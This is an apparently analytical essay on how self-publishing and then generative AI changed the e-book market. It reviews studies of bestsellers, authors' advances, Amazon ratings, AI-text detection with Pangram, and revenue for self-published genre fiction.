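Waldfogel and Reimers therefore searched bestseller lists for books that were originally self-published. They combined the lists with sales data for physical books and their own estimates for e-books, since no systematic e-book data existed. Originally self-published books began to appear on the lists in 2011. By 2013 they made up a tenth of both bestseller listings and estimated sales, and almost a third in romantic fiction.

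Self-published books went from practically no bestsellers to one in ten within about three years. This is strong evidence against Miller's fear that slush would drive readers away, because self-published books should then have lost readers in those years. The rise also largely meets Waldfogel's test of whether works that gatekeepers would have rejected make up a growing share of successes.

It does not quite meet the test, because publishers had not rejected some of these authors. Konrath told other authors not to sign with publishers. The romance writers Vi Keeland and Penelope Ward turned down every offer for *Cocky Bastard* because they expected to earn more by publishing it themselves, and the book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list in 2015. Books like theirs would probably have reached readers anyway, so they mainly show that self-publishing gave authors a better option, rather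 than that it gave readers more books.

The early successes were large. The author and blogger Bransford (2011) reported that Amanda Hocking, a 26-year-old novelist, sold more than 450,000 e-books in January 2011 alone, mostly at prices between 99 cents and $2.99. Andy Weir self-published *The Martian* in 2011. Crown, part of Random House, published it in 2014, and Weir's deal for his next book was worth at least $500,000. Jamie McGuire self-published the romance *Beautiful Disaster*, sold it to a publisher the next year, and returned to self-publishing in 2015 with a sequel that was sold in Walmart stores.

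The most famous example, E. L. James's *Fifty Shades of Grey*, is less clear-cut. It first appeared in May 2011 through a small Australian online publisher, The Writer's Coffee Shop, and an imprint of Random House took it over in March 2012. Alsever lists it as a self-published e-book with sales of 125 million copies. Readers did discover it outside the big publishers, but most of those copies were sold after a big publisher had distributed it widely to bookshops. Similarly, the one-in-ten figure covers books that began as self-published, so it is a good measure of where hits came from but not of how much money self-publishers made.

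Romance did better than other genres partly because its writers were better prepared. Christine Larson, who has studied them, told The Christian Science Monitor in *Romancing the tome* that the rest of the trade had ridiculed romance writers, so they formed their own networks, where published and aspiring authors helped each other. Newcomers therefore already had people to ask when self-publishing arrived. In Larson's account, as Inside Story describes it, major publishers went from "vague curiosity" about independent romance authors to serious commercial interest in the early 2010s.

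A newcomer without such friends could upload a book just as easily but had less chance of success. The platforms may also have treated authors unequally. *Inequalities of Platform Publishing* (Parnell, 2025) describes biases of race, gender and sexuality on popular self-publishing sites.

### Better deals and better guesses

Self-publishing also changed the bargain for authors who still wanted a publisher. Peukert and Reimers note that royalty rates vary little in traditional publishing, so authors and publishers bargain mainly over the advance, a lump sum paid before any copies sell. Suppose a publisher expects to make $50,000 from a novel before paying the advance. An author with no alternative might settle for $5,000. If she could make $15,000 by uploading the book herself, she would have no reason to accept a contract worth less than that, so she would get a better contract for the same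 book.

To test this, Peukert and Reimers collected more than 90,000 book and rights deals from 2002 to 2015. They compared the change in advances for romance, where self-publishing had caught on with authors and readers, with the change in genres where it mostly hadn't. On Smashwords, a self-publishing site, romance had roughly twice as many new titles as other genres in 2011, and after that about five times as many as the second-largest genre. Romance advances increased by about 15 percent relative to advances in the other genres. Comparing genres rules out explanations that would affect all of publishing equally, such as a recession. Peukert's summary in Publishers Weekly, *Digitization has made book publishing more efficient* (2022), reports that the final version of the study used almost 50,000 deals and put the increase at about 20 percent.

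The success of *Fifty Shades* is a rival explanation, since it could have led publishers to seek more romance and bid up the price. The 2018 paper argues against this, partly because the book's success did not seem to raise sales of other romance novels. Peukert acknowledged in Publishers Weekly that either explanation was possible. Romance authors would have benefited either way, but if *Fifty Shades* was the cause, the benefit did not come from their new freedom to self-publish.

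Publishers also got better at predicting which books would sell. An advance roughly reflects how well a publisher expects a book to sell, so comparing advances with later sales shows how accurate those expectations were. After the Kindle arrived, romance publishers less often overpaid for flops or underpaid for hits. In the study's final version, a romance author's advance predicted a place on *USA Today*'s list of the top 150 bestsellers 33 percent more accurately than before, relative to other genres. The publishers that seemed to invest most in data analysis, judging by their job advertisements, improved the most.

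The likely reason is that self-publishing gave publishers market research at no cost. Before 2008, an editor who wondered whether readers wanted a certain kind of romance had to publish one to find out. Afterwards she could check the sales ranks and reviews of books that other people had paid to produce. Even the failures helped by showing her what not to buy. This complicates the argument that bad books are only clutter, although the benefit went to publishers and the authors they signed, while unsuccessful authors bore the expense of the failures.

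Hviid, Izquierdo-Sanchez and Jacques, in *From publishers to self-publishing*, likewise conclude that authors are likely to get a larger share of the book industry's gains. All of this evidence concerns authors who could get a contract or had a realistic alternative to one, and records of book deals don't cover people who self-published a novel and sold few copies.

### How readers coped

Readers could quickly spot many of the bad books. An anonymous commenter on Konrath's blog in 2011 had checked dozens of free samples and found obvious spelling and grammar errors in almost every one. The commenter was baffled that such books were selling well despite one-star reviews warning about the errors. Konrath replied that people were becoming more tolerant of mistakes because they saw so many online.

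Three years later, in terribleminds' *Slushy Glut Slog* (2014), the novelist Chuck Wendig suggested picking ten self-published and ten traditionally published books at random, reading the samples, and counting the errors. He expected the self-published books to do considerably worse, and he was probably right. But this experiment would measure average quality, and readers rarely choose books at random. They use bestseller lists, friends' recommendations and, above all, other customers' ratings.

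In *Digitization and Pre-Purchase Information*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2020) set out to estimate what those ratings were worth. They took daily readings of price, sales rank and star rating for thousands of Amazon titles during 2018, and matched them with professional reviews of the same books. By following the same books over time, they could estimate how much a professional review or a change in star rating affected sales. They then used these estimates to model what readers would have bought without the information. Readers gain from the information by avoiding mistakes. A reader who pays $5 for a book worth only $2 to her loses $3, which she would have saved if a low rating had put her off buying it.

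One study found that star ratings were worth more than ten times as much to readers as professional reviews. A review in the *New York Times* can help one book a great deal, but customers rate far more books than critics can review. Miller had asked how long it would take for new gatekeepers to arrive. Most of them turned out to be ordinary customers, and Kindle readers did not have to wait because the ratings were already there.

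However, this system doesn't help books without ratings, and every new author starts with none. Fake reviews also make the ratings less reliable. The study shows that ratings were valuable to readers choosing among many books, but it doesn't show that they made up for all the problems caused by having so many.

### Kindle Unlimited and the shared pool

In July 2014 Amazon launched Kindle Unlimited, which lets readers borrow as many participating e-books as they like for a monthly fee. Self-published authors who enroll an e-book must sell it only through Amazon. Each month Amazon divides a pool of money among these authors, and the rule for dividing it turned out to matter a lot.

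At first a book earned one share whenever a borrower got past the first 10 percent. A 20-page booklet earned as much as a 500-page novel, and its reader had to turn only two or three pages to trigger the payment. Authors responded by writing shorter books or splitting long ones into instalments, and less scrupulous people uploaded pamphlets. In July 2015 Amazon switched to paying for each page read.

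That fixed one problem but created another, because Amazon's system could not always tell whether someone had read a page or skipped it. Some publishers put a link at the front of a book that sent readers to the back, so one click could count as hundreds of pages read. Others padded their books with old stories or machine-translated text. Amazon capped payment at 3,000 pages per reader for each book and later restricted bonus material.

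Honest authors were so angry because fake pages drew money from the same pool that paid them. Suppose the month's pool is $10 million and subscribers read 2 billion pages, so each page earns half a cent. If schemers add 200 million fake pages, the same $10 million is split across 2.2 billion, and everyone's pay per page falls by about 9 percent unless Amazon adds money. An author loses that share of her subscription income even if her readers never come across a padded book, so Brown's argument that nobody sees the flood doesn't apply here. This dilution came from Amazon's payment rule more than from the number of books on sale.

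### Who made money

By 2016, according to Alsever, self-published books made up 40 percent of 4 million Kindle titles and brought in 25 percent of Amazon's $2.3 billion in e-book revenue. That is an average of about $360 per self-published title for the year, before Amazon took its cut, and about $720 per title for the rest. Alsever describes the 4 million as books Amazon released that year, but the number looks more like its whole catalogue. If it was one year's releases, both averages were even lower, because older books earned some of the revenue.

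The revenue figures came from Author Earnings, a website that the self-published novelist Hugh Howey started with a programmer in 2014. Amazon did not publish sales, so they collected its bestseller rankings and estimated how many copies each rank represented. The trade journalist Cader (2014), in *The Discussion Over "Author Earnings" (Part 1)*, pointed out that the first report relied on a brief sample of genre lists and on Howey's own experience of how ranks relate to sales. The estimates may be well off, and Howey had an interest in making self-publishing look good. But even if the true revenue were double, each title would have brought in only about $720 on average.

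The typical title earned less than the average because a few hits took so much of the money. Hocking's sales in January 2011 must have brought in around $450,000 even if every copy sold for 99 cents, about as much as 1,200 average titles earned in all of 2016. This is consistent with Miller's forecast that sales would concentrate on a few names, although, as she noted, bestsellers already dominated the book trade before the Kindle. Nobody has shown that self-publishing made the concentration worse.

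The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, surveyed about 5,000 American authors and found that their median income from all writing was roughly $6,000 in 2017. Self-published authors were the only group whose book income had risen markedly since 2013, but they still earned much less than traditionally published authors. Konrath, who was making $1,300 a day in 2011, wrote that there was "enough for everybody" so long as writers worked hard and kept at it until they got lucky, but the need for luck was the important condition.

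### Literary merit and lost time

Bestseller lists show that many readers enjoyed self-published books, but they don't measure literary merit. Waldfogel looked for evidence of merit in the *New York Times* list of notable books and told The Verge in 2019 that none had come to market through self-publishing. He concluded that self-published books were displacing ordinary mass-market titles but not more serious reading. If he is right, self-publishing had little effect on literary novelists, and the authors who lost sales to newcomers were mostly those writing commercial fiction for publishers.

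A count of zero could also mean that the newspaper's critics seldom looked at self-published books. Waldfogel himself names *Still Alice* and *The Martian* among worthwhile novels that gatekeepers had passed over, according to *Why the Digital Era Is a Boon for Pop Culture*, strategy+business' review of his book *Digital Renaissance*. Giving critics a mix of self-published and traditionally published novels with the publishers' names removed could settle the question, but none of the studies of this period did this.

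The harm to readers is even harder to measure. Sales data record the books people bought, but not the half hour someone spent reading bad samples before giving up on finding a book. A reader who paid 99 cents for a reformatted pamphlet and was too embarrassed to ask for a refund is counted the same way as a satisfied customer. Miller worried mainly about these readers, and the rise of self-published bestsellers shows only that there were too few of them to stop the market from growing.

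## New books on Amazon since ChatGPT: how many, and how much they are read

From 2020 to mid-2022, authors and publishers released about 100,000 English-language e-books a month on Amazon. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by late 2025 the monthly figure was over 300,000. The most thorough study of these books, by Reimers and Waldfogel, examines how much of the increase came from AI and whether anyone was reading the new titles. They first published it in January 2026 and have revised it more than once. The figures below come from the May 2026 revision unless otherwise noted.

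### Counting the new books

Amazon doesn't announce how many books it adds, so Reimers and Waldfogel used its search page. For each of 30 categories and each month from January 2020 to December 2025, they searched for new e-books in English and recorded how many results Amazon reported. Amazon rounds totals above 10,000 to the nearest 10,000, so for the seven largest categories they added up the results from 148 subcategories instead. They left May 2024 out of their monthly chart because searches for that month returned oddly large numbers.

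Growth varied widely by subject. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022. The same ratio was 6.9 for sports and outdoors and 5.3 for self-help, but only about 3 for romance and 1.3 for literature and fiction. Releases in education and teaching fell slightly. The fastest growth was mostly in practical nonfiction, probably because a chatbot can write a short travel guide more easily than a novel.

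The book trade's own statistics looked different at first. Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026) gives Bowker's latest ISBN counts. Self-published ISBNs rose by 7.2 percent in 2023, fell by 3.5 percent in 2024, and then jumped by 38.7 percent in 2025, to 3.5 million. Traditional publishers' output grew by only 10 percent between 2022 and 2025.

The dip in 2024 is compatible with the Amazon figures. Bowker's data leave out KDP e-books because these carry Amazon's own identifiers, as Publishers Weekly explained in a report on the 2017 figures. ISBNs also overstate the number of separate works, since a novel issued in hardback, paperback and e-book needs three.

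Reimers and Waldfogel cited ISBN totals only up to 2024 and concluded that the increase in new books was largely confined to digital books and to Amazon. The 2025 figures weaken that conclusion. Six genres accounted for over half of that year's increase in ISBNs, including travel and self-help, which were among the fastest-growing genres on Amazon. Andrew Kovacs of Bowker thought new tools that help authors write, publish and market their books were one likely cause. He also mentioned that it has become easy to issue one title in several formats, which would raise the count without adding new works.

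### Detecting AI text

Reimers and Waldfogel checked 48,193 randomly chosen books for AI writing by running their 1,000-word previews through a detector made by Pangram Labs. The detector is an AI model trained on many examples of human and machine writing to tell them apart by their wording. It divides a long text into short passages and labels each one, so researchers can calculate what share of a book looks machine-written.

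*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent (human writing flagged as AI) and a false-negative rate of 0.14 percent (AI writing missed) for version 3.3 of the Pangram detector. If those rates held for Amazon previews, Pangram would wrongly flag only about 600 of the roughly 1.5 million human-written e-books released in 2025. That version came out in May 2026, so Reimers and Waldfogel probably used an earlier one, but their own data provide a good check on false positives. Almost nobody could have written a book with a chatbot before ChatGPT, and Pangram found AI text in almost none of the 9,923 previews from 2020 to 2022.

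A book counted as an AI book if Pangram found any AI text in its preview, even if its author had used a chatbot for only one paragraph. This rule makes little difference to the results. More than 95 percent of the previews were entirely AI or entirely human, and the typical mixed preview was about two-thirds AI.

Detectors' failure to catch AI books is a bigger worry. Dibia (2026) reports in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that leading detectors caught 97 percent of literary text generated by prompting alone, but only 3 percent of text from models given extra training on a particular author's books. Dibia thinks commercial AI books may be closer to the second case. That seems unlikely for most of them, since someone producing a travel guide in an afternoon has little reason to train a model first.

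Previews also show only the beginning of a book, so a book whose author wrote the first chapter and generated the rest would be counted as human-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books through Pangram and found that 17 percent contained some AI text, but no more than a quarter of the book. A preview could easily miss the AI text in books like these.

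If the detector were missing AI books on a large scale, the number of apparently human books should have shot up too. Multiplying Reimers and Waldfogel's yearly totals by their AI shares shows that it didn't:

| Year | New e-books | Share with detected AI | With detected AI | Without detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | close to 0 | close to 0 | about 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23.1% | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
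| 2024 | 1.84 million | 33.6% | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 52.7% | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

The AI share averaged 53 percent over 2025 but passed 60 percent during the year. AI-detected books account for about nine-tenths of the growth since 2022. Some of the 170,000 additional books without detected AI may be AI books that detection missed. The number missed could be higher if people also wrote fewer books themselves, but it would be an odd coincidence if a large number of undetected AI books so closely matched a fall in human-written ones.

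The AI books that Pangram misses are unlikely to be typical. A chatbot's draft that a careful author has rewritten is harder to detect than one published untouched, and is probably more likely to please readers. Counting such books as human-written would make AI books look less popular than they are.

### How much people read them

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most books, so they counted how many customers had rated each one. They sampled 160 titles per category per month where possible, 331,360 in all, and weighted the results to represent all ten million releases.

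The number of ratings a book has is a rough guide to its sales. Among Amazon e-books from 2017 to 2020 that were selling reasonably well, the correlation between log ratings and log sales was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months. Even at 0.6, ratings explain only about a third of the variation in sales. Data on these books can't show whether buyers of AI books are equally inclined to leave a rating.

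The AI-detected books were cheaper than the others, at about $8 against $16.50, and had fewer ratings, with an average of about 6 each against 82. But many of the human-written books came out between 2020 and 2022 and had years longer to collect ratings. To compare all the books at the same age, Reimers and Waldfogel recorded their ratings in February and April 2026. They used the two counts to measure how fast books of each age were gaining ratings, then projected each book's total to six years after release.

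On this measure, AI books received 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month. The gap is still large, but much smaller than the 14-fold difference in the raw averages. It shrinks partly because comparing books from the same month removes the extra time older books had to collect ratings. Some of the remaining change is statistical, because a few hits pull up the average of 82, while the 61 percent figure is calculated from logarithms, which give hits far less weight.

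The projection is least reliable for the newest books. A title from December 2025 had been on sale for only four months, so most of its projected six-year total is based on how older books gained readers, and nearly all the oldest of those were written without AI. If interest in AI books fades faster, the method overstates how much people will eventually read them.

Sales ranks provide a check that doesn't depend on ratings. Among books that had a rank in April 2026, the typical AI book ranked about 35 percent worse than a comparable human-written one. After allowing for books that had sold too little to have a rank, the difference was more than twofold. But very low readership was not limited to AI books. About half of all the sampled titles, including those from before ChatGPT, had no ratings.

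Readers also rated AI books slightly lower, at an average of 4.22 stars against 4.46. Star averages can hide strong complaints, however. Dibia studied 863 reviews of one to three stars on 78 Amazon bestsellers and found 38 in which the reviewer accused the book of being AI-written. The book with the most accusations had an average of 4.1 stars and more than 4,600 reviews, yet half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews contained this accusation.

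These accusations are weak evidence about who wrote a book. Two of them concerned books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Some reviewers evidently use "AI-generated" to mean bland or repetitive. Dibia also found that bestsellers with such accusations ranked no worse than the others, but the sample of 78 books included only bestsellers, so it left out any books that suspicion had kept off the lists.

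### The top 200 and the rest

Average ratings per book fell after 2022, and fell further in categories where releases grew faster. Both the hopeful and the pessimistic forecasts would predict that, so Reimers and Waldfogel also compared books at the same rank within their category and month. One of their methods estimates this equation:

ln(ratings) = category effect + month effect + φ ln(n)

Here n is the number of books released in a category that month. The category effect accounts for some subjects always being more popular, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect every category at once. The coefficient φ then measures how the number of ratings per book changes when a category has unusually many releases. For the average book, φ is about −0.62, so doubling the number of releases goes with 35 percent fewer ratings per book.

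For the 200 most-rated books in each category and month, the estimate of φ is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It then rises steadily down the ranking, reaching about 1.2 for books ranked below 600. At those ranks, doubling the number of releases goes with more than twice as many ratings for the book at a given rank.

The improvement further down the list is not very surprising, because adding books can hardly make the 800th best one worse. A category that used to have 700 releases a month had no 800th book. It is more surprising that the improvement starts so far down. The top 200 books in each of 30 categories add up to 6,000 a month, or about 6 percent of all monthly releases before ChatGPT. Someone who reads only the more popular new books would have noticed no gain.

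In the January 2026 version of the study, Reimers and Waldfogel converted ratings into estimated sales. By their estimate, the 100th-best book in a category and month sells an average of 2,291 copies in five years, and the 1,000th-best sells 397. The medians are much lower, at 686 and 57. Half the books at rank 1,000 therefore reach fewer than 60 buyers, although Reimers and Waldfogel described the added books as each reaching "thousands of consumers".

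Fifty-seven buyers may be enough to justify a book that took an afternoon to make. Kommers and colleagues made this argument for work with tiny audiences. A guide to a small town's hiking trails could be very useful to the few people who want one, but we can't tell from sales figures whether they got a useful guide or one with invented trails.

In 2023, none of the most-read new books in the sample contained detected AI text. By 2025 some did, although most AI books were still among the least read.

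### Newcomers and established authors

AI books could be less popular because AI makes books worse, or because less popular authors are more likely to use it. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors from book to book. They collected all 479,650 e-books released between 2008 and 2025 in eight smaller subcategories, including romantasy (romantic fantasy), world history and US travel. They then ran the detector on 9,120 recent books by about 6,400 of the authors.

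More than 40 percent of the books by authors who had started publishing since 2023 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of those by returning authors. Returning authors whose earlier books had been less popular used AI text more.

That 10 percent looks low. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors cited by Reimers and Waldfogel, 45 percent said they used AI to assist with their work. Of those who didn't use it, more than three-quarters thought it unethical. Most of the authors surveyed had started publishing by 2023. The most likely explanation for the difference is that many authors use a chatbot for outlines, research or marketing copy but write the sentences themselves.

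In these subcategories, an AI book released in 2025 received about 22 ratings for every 100 that a typical human-written book received. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the one with AI text received about 71 for every 100. The same-author loss of 29 percent is a little over a third of the overall loss of 78 percent, and the fraction for 2023 and 2024 was also between 35 and 40 percent. Most of the gap therefore reflects who uses AI. On the logarithmic scale that Reimers and Waldfogel used for their estimates, the same-author part is only about a fifth of the gap, which makes differences between authors look even more important.

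AI may not explain all of the gap between books by the same author, because authors choose which books to write with it. A novelist might write her main series herself and use a chatbot for a quick companion volume that would have sold less anyway. The comparison also leaves out authors with more than ten books, so it misses people who publish in bulk.

Reimers and Waldfogel have only thin evidence for their view that the same-author penalty has been falling because the technology has improved. The penalty fell from 35 percent in 2023 to 29 percent in 2025, but the margins of error are much wider than that difference. The decline almost disappeared when they also accounted for how many AI books an author had already written. The overall gap clearly narrowed, from 89 to 78 percent, but much of that could be because more capable authors took up AI.

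The January version comes close to the test that tracks each group of debut authors. Reimers and Waldfogel grouped authors by the month of their first book and counted how many of their books were among the 500 most-rated releases of the month they came out. Authors who started after ChatGPT's release had fewer books in the top 500 than earlier groups had at the same stage of their careers, and many more outside it. One newcomer had 456 titles in the eight subcategories, with 37 ratings in total.

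This fits the pessimistic forecast for newcomers. But with only 500 places a month, newcomers would lose some whenever established authors released more good books, even if the newcomers' own work had not changed. The January version also did not check for AI use, so its newcomers include people who wrote every word themselves.

Established authors, those who published their first book between 2010 and 2022, released more books from 2024. Their output had been steady until the middle of 2023, after allowing for the usual changes over a career. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) report in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, the latest revision of the study, that these authors' output of books written without AI was stable. The extra books therefore seem to be AI books, published in addition to the usual number of human-written ones.

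That is good evidence against crowding out, at least as measured by the number of books. But an "established author" here is anyone who had published at least one book by 2022, and the result describes them as a group, so some may have given up while others published more. It also doesn't show what each book earned.

### What the extra books are worth to readers

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much the AI books added to consumer surplus. Their fuller formula is:

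surplus ∝ ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

The sum runs over all new books in one year, and δ is the appeal of each book, which Reimers and Waldfogel worked out from its projected ratings. The 1 represents reading none of them. σ measures how interchangeable books are. When σ is zero, a new book competes with other books no more than with everything else a person might do. As σ approaches one, books become almost perfect substitutes, so another adds very little. Reimers and Waldfogel used 0.443, an estimate from their earlier work on Amazon ratings.

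They calculated the surplus from all new books published in a year, then recalculated it without the books in which they had detected AI. The difference is their estimate of the surplus that AI books added.

The formula looks complicated, but in practice the answer depends almost entirely on two numbers. Reimers and Waldfogel derive each book's appeal from its share of ratings, and they set the size of the potential market very high, at ten times the US population. With those choices, the algebra reduces to a close approximation:

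gain ≈ (1 − a)^−(1−σ) − 1

Here a is the AI books' share of all projected ratings. If a is 11.8 percent and σ is 0.443, the gain is 0.882 to the power −0.557, minus 1, which is about 7.2 percent. Working backwards from the published gains gives the share of ratings in each year:

| Year | AI share of new books | AI share of ratings (worked out from the gain) | Gain in surplus | Gain if σ is 0.75 or 0.25 |
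|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23.1% | 0.8% | 0.44% | 0.2% or 0.59% |
| 2024 | 33.6% | 5.6% | 3.26% | 1.45% or 4.38% |
| 2025 | 52.7% | 11.8% | 7.23% | 3.19% or 9.82% |

In 2025, AI books more than doubled the number of new titles, attracted about 12 percent of the ratings, and raised the estimated surplus by about 7 percent. The surplus figure covers only that year's new e-books. Readers can also choose from millions of older ones, so the gain would be a smaller share of everything they get from books.

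Like the simpler version, this formula leaves out the time and effort of searching for a book, and it can never show a loss. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore assumed that the effect was positive and estimated only its size. They acknowledged in a footnote to the January version that any added product raises the value of the available choices.

The method also treats every rating as a sign that someone benefited, so a one-star rating from a buyer who felt cheated raises a book's estimated appeal as much as a five-star rating does. Removing the AI books assumes that their authors would otherwise have published nothing. If some would have written a book without AI, AI added less than the estimate implies.

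The size of the benefit is still useful to know, because a little congestion could cancel it. Suppose that without AI books, a reader would get $10 a month of value from new e-books, beyond what she pays. On the 2025 estimate, AI books add about 72 cents. If they also add five minutes to her searching each month, and she values her time at $10 an hour, the lost time is worth 83 cents and she ends up slightly worse off. Nobody has measured how much search time AI books actually add. Good search results and reliable reviews could easily keep it close to zero.

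Consumer surplus also leaves out authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may gain from more variety and lower prices, but they say the net effect on welfare is unclear because authors may be worse off.

### From "a quarter to a half" to "only modestly"

The estimate of readers' gains has shrunk a great deal since the study first appeared. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by "a quarter to a half". They had not yet used a detector, so they compared two hypothetical worlds, one where all books came from the process that produced the 2020 to 2022 releases and one where all came from the 2023 to 2025 process.

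If both periods had had the same number of books, readers would have been 13 percent worse off in the later one, because its average book was less popular. With the actual numbers, 3.6 million books in the first period and 6.7 million in the second, they were 21 percent better off. Doubling the number of books from the earlier period gave a gain of 24 percent and tripling it gave 53 percent, and these two figures are the headline range.

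The larger scenarios added an unrealistic mix of books. To simulate a tripling, Reimers and Waldfogel drew titles at random from everything released between 2023 and 2025, most of which had no detected AI. The simulated shop therefore had many more popular human-written books as well as more AI ones. The detector later showed that the number of human-written books on Amazon hardly changed and that almost all the growth came from AI books that few people read.

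*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary published in May by NBER, the research organisation that issued the paper, gives smaller gains for the same kind of comparison. The gain is about 5 percent with the actual numbers and about 10 percent with a tripling, while the loss with equal numbers is still 13 percent. The summary does not explain the change.

Instead of comparing periods, the May revision removed AI books year by year, which produced the 7 percent figure. This isolates the effect of AI better, since the estimate no longer includes everything else that changed after 2022. But the May method only compares a fixed set of human-written books with and without AI books added, so it can't detect a loss from weaker books replacing stronger ones. The January method could, and it showed such a loss when the numbers of books were equal.

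In the abstract of the latest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel say that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly" but give no percentage. They also replaced "Quality" in the title with "Usage", which describes a count of ratings more accurately.

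## Self-published genre fiction: who earns what since 2023

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied daily Amazon sales of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. These data are a better guide to earnings than ratings, which give only a rough idea of how many people read a book. They chose genre fiction, such as romance, thrillers and fantasy, because its readers want a steady supply of new books with familiar plots, which suits anyone who can write quickly with a chatbot. They concluded in July 2026 that AI had diluted this market, so that even novels without AI text earned less than before. They have good evidence that AI books sell, but weaker evidence that those sales reduced other authors' earnings.

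### Which books, and what counts as a sale

One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data. Chakrabarty and colleagues started with all self-published genre novels from the period and dropped any whose Amazon sales rank never got better than 1.5 million, since such books sell almost nothing. They sampled 15,000 of the rest and got the full texts from authors, from libraries or by buying copies. A few hundred books had no usable sales records.

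The sample consists of fairly successful books. They sold an average of about 3,950 copies each in their launch window (pre-orders, release day and the next 90 days). That is more than Reimers and Waldfogel expected the 100th-best new book in a category and month to sell in five years. The two studies estimate sales differently, so their figures can't be compared precisely, but the sample clearly leaves out most of the books that hardly anyone reads. It is a reasonable group in which to look for lost earnings, because these writers were making money from their books.

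The study sorts the novels by how much of their text the Pangram detector flagged as AI text. "No AI text" means none was flagged, "light" means up to 25 percent, and "substantial" means more than 25 percent. None of the novels included a disclosure of AI use.

The study's revenue figures give only a rough idea of sales and are a poor measure of authors' incomes. They are the number of copies multiplied by the price, before Amazon takes its cut. The data do not separate Kindle Unlimited borrows from ordinary purchases, so it is unclear how much subscriber reading the totals include. If they include borrows, they overstate what people spent. For example, if a subscriber reads all 300 pages of a $4.99 novel and Amazon pays half a cent a page, the author gets $1.50, but the study would count $4.99. If the totals leave borrows out, they miss authors' subscription income, and a reader who switched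 from buying novels to borrowing them would look like a lost customer.

### How well the AI books sold

Novels with substantial AI text made up 20 percent of the titles but 12.1 percent of launch sales and 11.3 percent of launch revenue. Those with no AI text made up 62.9 percent of titles and 72.5 percent of revenue. Novels with light AI use had a share of revenue close to their share of titles.

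Within the substantial group, novels with more AI text earned much less. Chakrabarty and colleagues repeated their calculation with a cutoff of 50 percent, and subtracting one result from the other gives separate figures for books above and below that cutoff. Novels with between 25 and 50 percent AI text earned about 84 percent as much as the average book in the sample. Those above 50 percent, which made up most of the group, earned about 47 percent as much. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reported that nearly 1,000 of the novels were more than 90 percent AI text.

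These overall shares hide rapid growth. In the first quarter of 2023, novels with substantial AI text had 0.2 percent of all sales in the sample. By the second quarter of 2026 they had 20.3 percent. There were more of them, and each one also sold better than before, as the average launch revenue per book shows:

| AI text in the novel | Released in 2023 | Released in 2024 | Released in 2025 | Released January to March 2026 |
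|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $23,877 | $24,316 | $19,739 | $15,524 |
| Light | $16,911 | $20,182 | $19,218 | $11,590 |
| Substantial | $5,776 | $11,135 | $11,576 | $11,487 |
| All novels | $20,134 | $22,076 | $17,312 | $13,176 |

In 2023 the average novel with substantial AI text earned about a quarter as much as one with none. In 2025 it earned nearly three-fifths as much. Average revenue for novels with substantial AI text doubled in a year, which means each title was attracting more buyers, whether because the models improved or because more capable authors started using them. This table is hard to reconcile with Chakrabarty and colleagues' claim that AI reshaped the market through volume, "without competing on quality at all".

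AI novels are still less common among the bestsellers than in the sample as a whole, making up 10.5 percent of the top 5 percent by launch sales. In weekly rankings within each genre, their share of the top 25 places rose from 1.2 percent in early 2023 to 23.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. These rankings cover only the sampled books, not everything on Amazon.

### The 38-fold catalogue

The study's most dramatic figures are its least informative. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the total number of released books in the data grew 38.3-fold and the number selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Krass's summary for MIT, *AI-Assisted Writing*, repeated the 38-fold figure, and Rogelberg repeated the 19.2-fold one. Both presented the growth as a sign that books were entering the market faster than readers could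 absorb them.

The 38.3-fold growth in total novels overstates the increase in releases, because the data contain no books from before January 2023. Even if authors had released the same number every quarter, the total would have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters. Dividing 38.3 by 13 shows that the average quarter had about three times as many releases as the first one, which is still a large increase.

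The comparison with revenue has the same flaw. Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and half as much in each quarter after that. By the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 books are on sale, but total revenue is only about $200,000 because the older books earn very little. Revenue per book has fallen by 85 percent, from $1,000 to about $154, although each new novel earns as much as the first ones did. In the real data, revenue per book fell by 54 percent, so the drop alone is not evidence that AI hurt anyone.

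### Revenue per book at launch

The launch windows are a much fairer comparison because they cover the first 90 days after each book's release. Average launch revenue fell by 14 percent between the 2023 and 2025 books. Adding many weak AI novels would lower that average without reducing other books' sales, but the average for novels with no detected AI text also fell, by 17 percent. Undetected AI novels are unlikely to explain this drop, because they would have to make up about a third of the apparently human novels of 2025, assuming they earned as much as the detected ones.

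Revenue rose in 2024 for all three groups, when AI novels were already spreading, so the decline was not steady. Part of that rise may be an artifact of the data, which include pre-orders from up to a year before release but none from before January 2023. The data therefore omit most pre-orders for a novel released in February 2023. Including them would raise the 2023 figure and make the later fall look larger. Between 2024 and 2025 alone, revenue per novel with no AI text fell by 19 percent.

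The typical author's loss was much smaller than these averages. Median launch revenue for novels with no AI text fell by under 5 percent, from $6,640 to $6,334. The average still fell by 16 percent after limiting the influence of the most extreme books, so a handful of huge hits doesn't explain the drop. Most of the loss seems to have fallen on authors who were doing fairly well.

These novels also sold fewer copies, 3,844 on average compared with 5,282, while the average price per copy rose from $4.52 to $5.14. Chakrabarty and colleagues infer that demand for each book fell. It may have, but the higher prices could also explain some of the lost sales.

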